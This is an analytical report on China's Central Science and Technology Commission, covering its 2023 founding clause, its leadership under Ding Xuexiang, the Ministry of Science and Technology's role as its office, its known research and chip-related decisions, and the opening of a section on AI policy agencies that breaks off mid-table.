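# China's Central Science and Technology Commission: its leadership and its role in AI governance

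## What the Commission is and who runs it

The Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会) is a Chinese Communist Party body that sets national policy for science and technology. The Party created it in March 2023 under the Central Committee, above the government ministries that fund research, run laboratories and write the rules for new technologies such as AI. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, who also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven-member top body. The Commission publishes almost nothing under its own name. Outsiders know about it from the clause that established it, the titles state media give to officials, and passing mentions by ministries and local governments.

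In China the Party and the government have parallel structures, and the Party ranks higher. The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the government; it is led by the premier and includes the ministries. A Party commission is a panel of senior officials under the Central Committee who set policy that cuts across ministries, and the ministries carry it out. Each commission has an office that handles its daily business and can sit inside a government agency. For example, according to Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission makes internet policy, and its office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the state's internet regulator. The science commission has a similar arrangement with the Ministry of Science and Technology ("the Ministry").

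### The founding clause

The Commission owes its existence to one clause of a long plan for reorganising Party and state bodies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). Under the clause, the Commission is to:

- coordinate the building of a national innovation system and the reform of how the state manages science;
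- study and deliberate on major national strategies, plans and policies for science and technology;
- coordinate the handling of major strategic problems in the field;
- determine the country's strategic research tasks and major research projects;
- coordinate the layout of "strategic" research forces such as national laboratories;
- coordinate the integration of military and civilian technology.

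Most of these verbs are weak, but "determine" is stronger. It applies to research tasks and projects, so the most concrete power the clause gives the Commission is choosing what the state will research. The clause also makes the Commission a "decision-making and coordinating body" of the Central Committee, which is more than an advisory panel. It does not empower the Commission to license products or penalise companies, and it does not mention AI or chips.

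The same plan set up a Central Financial Commission with its own new office, which counts as a Party institution. The plan created no new office for the science commission and gave that work to the restructured Ministry of Science and Technology instead. A State Council ministry therefore works for a Party commission that outranks it.

The clause also abolished four older leading groups, which are temporary or semi-permanent committees of senior officials. One was a "central" group that dealt with the construction of national laboratories, and the other three were "state" groups: the State Science and Technology Leading Group, a group for structural reform of the science system, and a group for the medium- and long-term science plan. Two expert bodies survived. The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, which the Party convened in 2019 to advise the top leadership, now reports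 to the Commission. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, formerly a decision-making body of the State Council, became an expert committee under the Commission's leadership. Asia Society concludes that these changes significantly weakened the State Council's role in science policy relative to the Party apparatus. That seems right on paper, since most of the bodies abolished or moved were on the government side.

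Under the plan, provincial Party committees were to set up counterparts to suit local conditions. According to the research firm China Policy, the deadline was the end of 2023 for the central reforms and the end of 2024 for the provinces.

The clause gives only one reason for these changes, which is to strengthen the Central Committee's "centralized and unified leadership" over science and technology. It does not mention foreign technology restrictions, but outside observers infer that they were also a motive. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, wrote that people widely saw the move as an attempt to speed up technology development and self-sufficiency amid rising tension with the United States. Asia Society likewise traces Xi Jinping's growing concern with self-reliance to American tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The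 inference is fairly safe and fits the timing, since Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China five months before the plan appeared.

### How Ding's post came to light

The Commission first met in July 2023. The Ministry announced on its website that its officials were studying the outcome of the meeting, but no official source published the names of the people in charge, so analysts had to guess. Emerald Expert Briefings' *Reform will streamline science and technology in China* (2023), published that May, named Xi as the likely chair. This was a sensible guess at the time because Xi chaired the Party's commissions for reform and for military-civil fusion and, as far as outsiders knew, the one for cyberspace.

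The guess was wrong. On 25 June 2024, the state news agency Xinhua reported on a speech to the country's leading scientists, and its article, *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), identified the speaker, Ding, as director of the Commission. The Party had created the Commission fifteen months earlier. It is unclear from the article, which was about the speech and not the appointment, when Ding took the post or whether anyone held it before.

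Ding's background suits the job. Goodrich reports that he has an undergraduate degree in engineering and a master's in scientific management, and that he spent nearly two decades as a materials researcher, research administrator and deputy head of Shanghai's science and technology commission. Goodrich also calls Ding the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee, but Xi has a degree in chemical engineering. Ding's career in research and its administration sets him apart from the other members. He is also close to Xi, having worked under him in Shanghai in 2007 and later served as Xi's chief of staff in Beijing.

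Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more in his third term. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Zheng that it suggested Xi felt more politically secure than in his first two terms. The evidence for this reading is that Premier Li Qiang took charge of the new financial commission in 2023, and Cai Qi, another Standing Committee member, took over the cyberspace commission from Xi himself, a handover that did not become public until 2024. Goodrich prefers a different explanation, that Xi probably thinks someone with deep familiarity with science should run the Commission.

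These readings could both be true, since delegation explains why the director is not Xi, and technical knowledge explains why it is Ding rather than another trusted member. Alternatively, the chair may have gone to whoever held the science portfolio, much as the financial commission went to the premier. Zheng notes that Ding became the State Council's lead official on science in 2023. No Chinese official has publicly explained the choice.

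### Three posts, one official

Ding's three posts carry different powers. As a member of the Standing Committee, Ding shares in the Party's top decisions on every subject. As first-ranked vice premier (newspapers often write "executive vice premier"), Ding is the premier's senior deputy and supervises science for the State Council. As director, Ding leads the Commission. Ding may also be a deputy director of the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission and head of its office, since Asia Society lists the executive vice premier in both roles. That commission's work overlaps with the last duty in the founding clause, so Ding could issue instructions on dual-use research through either commission or the State Council.

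A speech or decision by Ding, the Commission's director, is not automatically an act of the Commission. On 8 July 2026, for example, he gave medals to foreign scientists who had won a state prize. According to Xinhua's *丁薛祥接见国际科技合作奖获奖外国专家* (2026), he congratulated them on behalf of the Chinese government. Although the subject was science, this was an act of the State Council. Good evidence that the Commission was involved has to come from a document or official statement that names it.

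Ding's titles in news reports changed during 2026, which might look like a change of job. In late January, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still listed Ding as the Commission's director. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), published in July, and *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026), published in October, omit that title. The Chinese readouts, Xinhua's *丁薛祥在两院院士大会第二次全体会议上强调* (2026) for July and Wang's *丁薛祥会见2026年国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话部分外宾* (2026) for October, give the same two titles as the English versions, Standing Committee member and vice premier, so translation does not explain the omission.

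| Date | Occasion | Title Xinhua gave Ding, besides Standing Committee member |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2024 | National science conference, combined with the assemblies of the two national academies | Commission director |
| 26 January 2026 | National conference on science and technology | Commission director |
| 8 July 2026 | Medals for foreign scientists | Vice premier |
| 9 July 2026 | Assemblies of the two national academies | Vice premier |
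| 21 October 2026 | Meeting with guests of the International Science Council | Vice premier |

On these five occasions Xinhua used one title or the other, never both, which suggests that its editors pick the title that fits the event. Both reports that use "director" come from national science conferences, whereas the July 2026 speech was to the academies' assemblies. However, the 2024 meeting included those same assemblies, and a quiet handover in the spring of 2026 would have produced much the same pattern. But no report names a successor, and an omitted title is weak evidence of a dismissal. Ding most likely still directs the Commission in late 2026, though the last public confirmation was in January.

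### The office and the other members

Below Ding, the best-known figure is Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology. By most accounts Yin directs the Commission's office, though Goodrich treated the minister's leadership of the office as commonly believed, not officially disclosed. The legislature appointed Yin minister in October 2023 to replace Wang Zhigang, as China Daily's *Yin Hejun appointed as minister of science and technology* reported. If the office job comes with the post of minister, Wang held it when the Commission first met.

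Yin, like Ding, began his career in research. South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive* reports that he earned a master's degree in radiophysics and a doctorate in electromagnetic theory and microwave technology, directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Electronics, and became a vice-president of the academy in 2008. Yin then served as a vice minister of science, deputy mayor of Beijing and deputy Party secretary of Tianjin. Ding's and Yin's backgrounds give a little support to Goodrich's view that Xi wanted people who know science, although a science minister is likely to have a science degree anyway. Yin was still in post on 30 October 2026, when Liu (2026) reported in *科技部党组召开会议传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* that Yin had chaired a meeting of the Ministry's Party group as its secretary and as minister. Liu gives Yin no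 Commission title.

Lists of the Commission's leadership also name Lin Xin, a vice minister, as deputy director of the office. The Ministry of Science and Technology's official biography, *Lin Xin* (2022), records two law degrees from Peking University, a short period in the State Council's legislative office, and then more than two decades in the Ministry's departments for policy and regulation. Lin later ran the national office for science awards and the Ministry's department for policy, regulation and the innovation system. This experience is relevant to the Commission's first duty, which is to reform how the state manages science.

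Lin's present position is harder to confirm than Yin's. The Ministry of Science and Technology's undated *Leadership* page lists Lin as a vice minister, and GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Science and Technology* (2026) lists Lin in that role at a press conference on 18 March 2026. According to Caixin's *人事观察｜出身军工系统 中组部副部长张光军转岗科技部* (2026), the vice minister Chen Jiachang stepped down on 31 May, and the government announced Zhang Guangjun's appointment to the Ministry on 26 June. Zhang had spent 27 years at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, a weapons research institution, and then more than six as a deputy head of the Party's personnel department. Caixin reported no change to Lin's post. It is unknown whether Zhang has any role in the Commission's office.

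Beyond these three names, the membership is mostly guesswork. Goodrich found that the Ministry of Natural Resources had disclosed a seat, and inferred that ministers from the other main science-related ministries very likely have seats too. This is plausible because the Commission coordinates ministries, but one ministry's disclosure does not establish which others belong. Goodrich also found signs of two tiers, "full members" and "standing committee members". If so, a small inner group can do some of the Commission's business without convening the full membership. This standing committee would be separate from the Politburo Standing Committee. Who belongs to it and what it may decide alone remain secret.

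The Commission's size and the names of any deputy directors also remain undisclosed. Goodrich could not establish how much authority it has over military research, or whether it manages large scientific facilities, which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, still seemed to do. State media credited the Commission with having "created a new atmosphere for China's S&T work" but gave no details. Goodrich concludes that China's leaders have decided the outside world is better off not knowing their plans for science. That may be right, but some of this secrecy is normal for a Party commission. Asia Society could not establish the current membership of the reform commission either, though it considers that commission arguably the most influential body in the country.

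## How the Ministry of Science and Technology became the Commission's office

The plan that created the Commission in March 2023 also restructured the Ministry and gave it the work of the Commission's office. The Ministry gave up several policy areas, four grant-management centres and the running of individual research projects. It kept long-term planning, basic research and the biggest national projects.

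Part of the 2023 reorganization reversed a 2018 reform, in which the Ministry absorbed the agency that recruits foreign experts and began to supervise the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research (State Council, 2018). The 2018 reform also aimed to stop Ministry officials from managing research projects directly by leaving that work to eight specialist agencies. In *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) treat the 2023 changes as a tacit admission that this effort had failed. Four of the agencies had stayed under the Ministry's direct control, and officials had apparently kept supporting their pet projects and preferred researchers.

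Scientists had complained about this for far longer. In 2004 the biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors argued in *Nature* that the Ministry's staff lacked the expertise to manage so much research money, and they proposed changes much like those made in 2023. The Ministry might therefore have lost its project work even if the Party had never set up a new commission.

### The duties that left

Xiao Jie, then secretary-general of the State Council, explained the transfers to the legislature on 7 March 2023. The table also gives the four centres' 2022 science budgets, taken from Naughton and colleagues.

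| What left the Ministry | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Planning and policy for rural science and technology | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Planning and policy for science that serves social development | NDRC, environment ministry, National Health Commission and others |
| Planning for high-technology industry; technology parks; technology markets and intermediaries | MIIT |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
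| Rural Technology Development Center (2.24 billion yuan) | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Center for Biotechnology Development (2.87 billion yuan) | National Health Commission |
| Administrative Center for China's Agenda 21, which handles environmental and climate projects (5.56 billion yuan) | National Natural Science Foundation |
| High-Tech Research and Development Center (13.29 billion yuan) | National Natural Science Foundation |

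The four centres had combined budgets of about 24 billion yuan. Almost 19 billion of that belonged to the two that moved to the Natural Science Foundation, which the Ministry still manages under the reform plan. So the Ministry lost direct control of all this money but kept indirect control of nearly four-fifths of it.

The Ministry's loss of the technology parks was more clear-cut, and Naughton and colleagues call it probably the most consequential. In 2020 the 169 national high-technology zones produced 13.3% of China's GDP, and companies in them accounted for 49% of all corporate research spending. The Ministry directed the zones through one of its centres, although it did not own them. This control gave its officials money, discretion and many local subordinates eager to please them. Some accounts from mid-2023 described the transfer as still contested.

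Xiao also told the legislature that the Ministry would stop taking part in reviewing and managing specific research projects. It would instead supervise the agencies that do this work, check on progress and judge the results. Chinese commentators call this "separating the athletes from the referees".

### The duties that stayed

The Ministry kept eleven duties, including basic and applied basic research, national laboratories, major national science projects, international cooperation, research integrity and the national science awards. The plan also strengthened the Ministry's role in strategic planning, reform of the science system, coordination of resources and inspection. Much of this matches the Commission's remit. On the whole, the Ministry kept the work the Commission would need its office to do and lost work that another ministry could take over.

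The Ministry also has to promote what the Party calls the "new-style whole-of-nation system". As Naughton and colleagues describe it, the government sets a target, usually a specific product and often one that China has to import. It makes one organisation, typically a state-owned company or research institute, responsible for reaching the target, and that organisation assembles a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies. The government wants these consortia to cover every step from research to use. Provinces have set up hundreds of their own, so the Ministry has to help decide which ones deserve national support.

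The Ministry now has to do this without some of the relevant powers. It is responsible for the national technology transfer system, but MIIT guides the parks and intermediaries that bring researchers and companies together. It is also responsible for scientific talent, but another ministry recruits foreign talent. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* warned in 2023 that dispersing duties could make policy harder to coordinate. There is also an argument for dispersing them, at least in medicine. Naughton and colleagues cite Xie Xiaoliang, who argued that joint management of drug and vaccine research by the Ministry and the health commission had slowed China's response to COVID-19.

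### One ministry, two superiors

Under the reform plan, the restructured Ministry takes on the duties of the Commission's office "as a whole" (整体承担). The plan does not assign them to a particular department or bureau, so in principle any part of the Ministry can work for the Commission, including its planners, its lawyers and its specialists in particular technologies. The Ministry also remains a department of the State Council, so it answers to both the government and the Party. In practice, both lines of authority run through Ding, who has a post in each. If they conflicted, the Party's authority would presumably prevail. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian 2023) describes the Commission as having jurisdiction over the Ministry.

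The Ministry had done similar work before. From 2018 it housed the office of the now-abolished State Science and Technology Leading Group, which Premier Li Keqiang chaired. Since 2023 it has served a higher-ranking and more powerful body. The leading group mainly coordinated, whereas the Commission makes policy and, according to Naughton and colleagues, can issue authoritative documents in its own name.

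The Commission rarely seems to act in public, which makes it hard to tell who decided what. The best example is a set of rules on ethics reviews of research, dated September 2023. According to the notice that accompanied the rules, the Commission had "agreed" to them. Ten bodies then issued them jointly, with the Ministry listed first. The notice carries a Ministry document number, and the Ministry has the power to interpret the rules. It is fairly safe to infer from these details that the Ministry was the main drafter.

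Before the reform, this kind of consent came from the government. In February 2023 the National Health Commission, the Ministry and two other agencies published rules on ethics reviews in medicine and the life sciences, and their notice cited the State Council's consent. The comparison is imperfect because the health commission led the earlier rules, which covered a narrower field. The September rules also had a military signatory, the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which does not answer to the State Council. Consent from a Party body could cover both civilian and military signatories.

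The Ministry also issues documents on its own authority, so not everything it publishes is a decision of the Commission. In June 2025, for example, it revised the detailed rules for the national science awards by ministerial order, an ordinary instrument of government. The order is the Ministry's own, although the rules require officials to report major matters about the awards to the Party's central leadership.

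The Ministry's closest parallel is the CAC, which is both a regulator and a Party office. Sheehan makes this comparison in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and writes that the 2023 reform turned the Ministry from a mainly state organisation into one increasingly oriented towards the Party. The CAC has gone further in that direction. Sheehan calls it fundamentally Party-centric, and the reform plan refers to it by its Party name but lists the Ministry among the departments of the State Council. The CAC writes and enforces binding rules for companies, while the Ministry mostly plans, advises and helps to fund research.

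### Whether the Ministry grew weaker

In their introduction to the reform plan, translators at Georgetown's CSET listed "a weakened Ministry of Science and Technology" among its highlights. They gave no argument for this, but the list of transfers supports it. Jackson Martin, an analyst at MacroPolo, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the think tank's *The Technocracy* (2024).

Martin notes that a Chinese ministry cannot easily give orders to another ministry of the same rank, so earlier leading groups ended up as "cat herders". In Martin's view, the Commission is different because it sits at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee and has the authority to allocate funding. Since the entire Ministry is the Commission's office, other agencies will treat anything the Ministry issues as the will of the top leadership. The Ministry gave up managing projects and gained the power to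 tell its peers what their projects should achieve. Asia Society had also expected a "leaner but more powerful" ministry, and Naughton and colleagues predicted more authority with less money.

Martin's claim that anything the Ministry issues carries the leadership's authority is too broad. If it were true, the ethics notice would not have needed to mention the Commission's consent. This suggests that the Ministry's name alone still carries less authority than its name with the Commission's consent.

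Later evidence on research programmes supports Martin, with some reservations. Other ministries now run much of the National Key R&D Programme, a large set of state research grants aimed at national needs. In December 2025, for example, MIIT (2025) invited applications for seven programmes, on subjects such as industrial software, intelligent robots and advanced computing. The transfer of duties was therefore real, but MIIT made the call under rules that the Ministry and the finance ministry had issued in 2024, and applicants had to file through the Ministry's online system. Those rules let the Ministry propose which body should lead each programme. They also require the lead bodies to submit their own detailed rules to the two ministries for checking before publishing them. Some lead bodies, such as the Chinese Academy of Engineering, cite the Commission's decisions in their detailed rules.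 The Ministry can also use its final evaluation of a programme when considering who should lead the next one.

The Ministry would not have this kind of hold over its peers if it had simply lost out. However, the hold is not entirely new, since the 2024 rules replaced a 2017 version that predates the Commission. There is also little public evidence of how the Ministry behaves when a powerful ministry disagrees with it.

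In areas other than research funding, the evidence fits the Georgetown description better. MIIT is responsible for the parks and for planning high-technology industry, and Sheehan finds that the Ministry has been less involved in domestic AI regulation since 2023. But losing duties is poor evidence that an agency has lost power overall. The same reform plan moved digital planning and smart cities from the cyberspace commission's office (the CAC) to a new National Data Bureau, yet the CAC remained China's main AI regulator.

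On balance, Martin is more accurate about research, which is the Commission's main business. The Ministry now administers less itself but has more influence over what other bodies administer. Much of this added authority depends on the Commission's standing and on Ding's willingness to back the Ministry against other agencies, and the Party could move the office elsewhere in another reorganisation.

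### "The OSTP of China"

Sheehan reports that people at the Ministry describe its new role as "the OSTP of China", after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The American office advises the president on science and coordinates policy across federal agencies. It helps set priorities for their research budgets but does not award research grants.

As intended, the reform moved the Ministry away from choosing projects and towards advising the leadership and coordinating other agencies. Martin also compares the Commission to the White House and the Ministry to "a more powerful OSTP" that puts the leadership's plans into effect.

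Sheehan doubts that the parallel is strong, because the Ministry has a more hands-on role in allocating money. The 2025 funding rules for the National Key R&D Programme show how this works:

- The body that leads a programme estimates its cost. The Ministry checks the estimate against the programme's approved plan, and the finance ministry sets the total.
- Each year the finance ministry takes the Ministry's opinion into account, sets the programme's budget and sends the money to a specialist agency.
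- The lead body approves individual projects, and the agency pays the researchers.

The Ministry also coordinates the distribution of tasks and resources across programmes, and it can adjust them as they proceed. The finance ministry makes the final decision on budgets and the lead bodies choose the projects, but the Ministry of Science and Technology has a formal role at several steps between the setting of a national priority and the award of a grant.

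The Ministry also still has a role in grant-making. In 2025 its international cooperation department issued a call for joint research projects with foreign partners under the same national programme. The Ministry manages the Natural Science Foundation, which had a budget of about 43 billion yuan in 2023. It can also make regulations by ministerial order. The White House office has no comparable powers. An American equivalent would combine that office with parts of a federal department, supervise the National Science Foundation, and answer to a party committee as well as the government.

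## What the Commission has been seen to decide: research money, projects and chips

The Commission does not publish its decisions, so outsiders piece them together from what other bodies announce. A ministry may mention that the Commission approved a new project, or a city may report that the Commission chose it for a research centre. Goodrich collected such disclosures up to September 2024.

This method can show that a decision exists, and sometimes who made it. It rarely shows who proposed the decision, who objected, or whether the Commission changed anything before agreeing. The sample is also skewed, because ministries and cities like to announce new projects and titles but have little reason to publicise refusals and are not allowed to disclose secrets. A lack of disclosures about a sensitive field such as chips is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is inactive there.

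### The known decisions

According to a Beijing municipal report that Goodrich cites, the Commission had met at least three times by January 2024. Goodrich infers that it meets about once a quarter. Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, gives the same estimate but apparently relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The estimate also rests only on the Commission's first ten months, and a new body may meet more often than an established one.

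Goodrich's list of decisions mixes documented approvals with one that is only inferred:

| Decision | Source of the disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil exploration (2023) | Not named by Goodrich | Documented, but the approval came from the Commission's office |
| Regional innovation plan (November 2023) | A Xi'an news outlet | Documented |
| Beijing's and Shanghai's plans for innovation zones | Local governments | Documented |
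| Rules for central funds that support local science | Ministry of Finance | Documented |
| "Megaproject" on deep-earth exploration and mining | China Geological Survey | Documented |
| "Megaproject" on smart electricity grids (2024) | National Energy Administration, which announced the project but no approval by the Commission | Inferred |

Megaprojects are large state research programmes, each with a single broad goal. The deep-earth project covers basic science, equipment and specific mining projects. Cheung asks whether the Commission draws up new projects or mainly carries out an existing list of one or two dozen. The deep-earth project was not on China's original list, so the Commission has approved at least one addition, although the idea may have come from the geologists.

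The Commission has probably approved other major projects. Yin, the science minister, said in a July 2024 interview that it had approved several, but Cheung found a public announcement only for the deep-earth project. Goodrich reasons that because the Commission approved that project, it likely approved the smart-grid project too. This is plausible, since deciding on major projects is one of the Commission's founding duties, but no agency has confirmed it.

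Geology may feature so heavily in this list because the Ministry of Natural Resources is unusually open, so the list does not show that the Commission cares more about mining than about chips. The China Geological Survey belongs to the ministry, which has also disclosed that its minister, Wang Guanghua, was a member of the Commission.

The Xinjiang laboratory is weaker evidence of the Commission's power than it looks. The Commission's office approved it, but that office is the Ministry, which was already responsible for national laboratories. The approval may have been ordinary ministerial work done in the Commission's name.

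The regional plan looks more like a decision by the Commission itself. It selected Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong part of the Greater Bay Area as "international" innovation centres, and Chengdu-Chongqing, Wuhan and Xi'an as "regional" ones. Goodrich also found signs that the Commission wanted to evaluate these clusters and to centralise the approval and siting of national laboratories and several kinds of national innovation centre. It is unclear how far that effort got.

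When the finance ministry published the rules on central funds, it described them as a major effort by the Commission, which had reviewed and approved them. Yunnan's draft rules for spending its share, for example, list first the major research tasks that the Commission has decided on and that Yunnan is to lead. The same category includes tasks chosen by Yunnan's own leaders or its provincial science commission. The fund also pays for technology zones and provincial research centres, so the Commission's tasks compete with local ones for money.

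### How the Commission supervises research programmes

The best-documented mechanism concerns the National Key R&D Programme. The 2024 general rules for its grants set out the basic procedure, and MIIT's version is the most informative of the detailed rules that lead bodies wrote. Taken together, the two sets of rules produce this sequence:

1. MIIT proposes a research topic to the Ministry, which weighs it against other proposals and sends its choices up for approval. If the topic is urgent, or follows an instruction from the central leadership, MIIT can apply directly to the Commission's office for a faster decision.
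2. MIIT writes a plan for the programme, with goals, milestones and an estimated cost. The Commission's office and the finance ministry review it, and are supposed to press MIIT to concentrate on major national needs and set ambitious targets.
3. The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, the expert body that reports to the Commission, gives its opinion before the plan goes up for final approval.
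4. MIIT invites applications and approves individual projects, which have to fit the approved plan.
5. The Commission's office checks progress at key milestones and carries out spot inspections. By the end of each November, MIIT sends it a report on major projects.

Goodrich describes the reports in the last step as semi-annual, but MIIT's published rules require them once a year. MIIT also sends the Ministry a separate annual report on each programme by the end of December.

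The general rules never mention the Commission. They have the Ministry and the finance ministry review plans and check milestones. In MIIT's version, the Commission's office does both, and the finance ministry joins it only in reviewing plans. Mostly the same people probably do the work either way, but MIIT may find it harder to resist a Party office than a ministry of its own rank.

The Commission's priorities can also affect funding through this sequence, because a ministry has no basis for inviting applications without an approved plan, and the Commission's office helps to decide whether the plan is good enough. According to MacroPolo, ministries' projects must match the Commission's goals to get public research money. However, the rules do not specify whether the Commission, its director or someone else gives the final approval, and there is no public record of the Commission turning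 a plan down.

According to MacroPolo, by December 2024 the Commission had worked through the Ministry to compel MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt rules that emphasise the Commission's oversight. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its projects would remain eligible for central funding. The lead bodies had to write detailed rules, so "compel" is partly right, but they acknowledged the Commission in different ways. The environment ministry's rules place its work "under the leadership of" the Commission, and the engineering academy's rules begin with the aim of carrying out the Commission's decisions. The National Natural Science Foundation's rules, issued in January 2025, open by citing the Central Committee and the State Council instead. The wording would probably be more uniform if the Ministry had dictated it.

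MacroPolo doubts that formal authority will be enough to coordinate so many agencies. The rules give some grounds for this doubt, because MIIT writes the plan, chooses the agency that manages the grants, approves the projects and reports on the results. It can therefore present work it already wanted to do as serving the Commission's priorities.

Much depends on whether the Commission's office has enough staff to notice. Cheung reports that before the 2023 reform the Ministry had 364 authorised posts, or more than 1,000 staff counting its 23 affiliated bodies. That would make the office far larger than that of any other Party commission, but its staff also have to run the Ministry. Cheung calls the double workload "herculean", though he thinks the Ministry is well placed to cope because it has long supervised research programmes.

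### What the provincial commissions reveal

Cheung counts more than ten provincial science commissions by mid-2024. In many of them the provincial Party secretary and the governor serve as co-directors, which puts science higher on the provincial agenda than it usually was. The Yunnan draft suggests that these commissions can have real influence, since a provincial commission may choose tasks funded by central money.

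Goodrich looked at nearly half a dozen of their meetings for clues about the national Commission. Their main priorities were "bottleneck" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers, and stronger Party leadership of science. They also wanted better coordination of funding, laboratories, state-owned companies and universities. Goodrich infers that the national Commission probably has the same focus.

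That is a reasonable guess, because provincial bodies tend to copy the centre, but the evidence is indirect. The provincial meetings repeatedly cited the "four facings", Xi's slogan that scientists should attend to the global frontier of research, the economy, national needs and people's health. Xi introduced it in 2020, well before the Commission existed, and it also appears in the general rules for research grants. A province that repeats it may be using standard Party language rather than passing on something it learned from the Commission. Provincial meetings are an even poorer guide to subjects that the centre keeps to itself, such as weapons research.

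### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Chips are the most important bottleneck technology, and the case where it is easiest to overstate what outsiders know about the Commission. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print the small features that leading AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It built a working prototype in 2001 and took almost two more decades to reach commercial production. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales.

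According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and that some of them worked under false names. It filled nearly an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the team had struggled to obtain systems like those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

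Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) judged that the prototype would change little in the near term, since China still could not make chips as good as Nvidia's. But the prototype did make some earlier assessments outdated, including *Breakthroughs or Boasts* by the Washington think tank CSIS, which was written before the Reuters report and described EUV as firmly out of China's reach. CSIS also warned that Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. That warning applies less to a project the government was trying to hide, although Reuters' anonymous sources could have exaggerated too.

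There was more public news in 2026, most of it about parts of the problem:

- In July, Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported that China had begun to produce its own machines of an older type, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.
- In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reported that Huawei was funding lithography suppliers and pushing their machines into the factories of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The flagship DUV machine used Zeiss lenses.
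- In October, a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, as WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported.
- Also in October, a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability still to solve.

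Three to five years from October 2026 is 2029 to 2031, which fits the 2030 estimate better than the government's 2028 target. The comparison is rough because a light source is only one component and there is no public evidence that this one is meant for the Shenzhen machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also concluded that China was still well behind.

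Ding links the Commission to the Shenzhen project. Reuters wrote that the project falls under China's semiconductor strategy, and that state media have identified Ding, the Commission's director, as running that strategy. Ding is also a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and could supervise chips in either role. Reuters did not report that the Commission had approved, funded or discussed the machine.

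The project also appears to have begun before the Commission existed. Reuters called the prototype the culmination of a six-year government effort and traced the recruitment of foreign-based chip experts to 2019, four years before the Party created the Commission. The Commission may have taken over supervision of the project later. Goodrich found almost no public references linking the Commission to semiconductors, but considered it almost certain to have a role out of public view. That is probably right, since the Commission is responsible for determining the country's strategic research tasks, but nobody has documented a specific decision it made on chips.

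### Military technology and the final say

The Shenzhen project was classified on national security grounds, and advanced chips have military as well as civilian uses, so another body might be in charge. Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, describes three high-level bodies that share responsibility for strategic technology:

- The Commission deals mainly with civilian science and technology.
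- The Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission oversees technology with both civilian and military uses.
- The "995" leading group, under the Central Military Commission, is responsible for defence technology. It shares its name with a weapons programme that China began after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

This division is less clear in practice. Xi has called for China to merge its civilian and military strengths in the most important technologies, and Cheung lists semiconductors, AI and quantum information among the obvious candidates. He expects the Commission to oversee the civilian side of this effort while the military bodies handle the rest. That would give the Commission some authority over technologies that matter to the armed forces, but not over weapons research. Cheung infers this from the founding clause and the other bodies' roles, and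 no published document defines the boundary between the civilian and military sides. His account also leaves open who supervises a machine that could make chips for both phones and missiles.

Even on civilian matters, the Commission does not make the final decision. Cheung expects it to oversee the drafting of major strategies and settle disagreements between agencies, and the Politburo Standing Committee then to approve the result. The Commission reports to Xi, either directly or through the Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission, so Xi keeps the final decision. As evidence of his influence, Cheung cites a July 2023 notice in which a department of the Ministry told staff to study the "spirit" of the Commission's first meeting together with Xi's guidance on science. The notice adds little, because Party members cite Xi in study sessions on almost every subject. Xi's position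 as head of both the Party and the military is stronger evidence.

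## Where the Commission stands in AI policy

Four agencies do most of the work on AI policy in China. One of them is the Ministry, but it no longer leads. Sheehan described the division of labour in 2026:

| Agency | Main work on AI | Senior leaders above it |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces binding rules | Cai Qi, who chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
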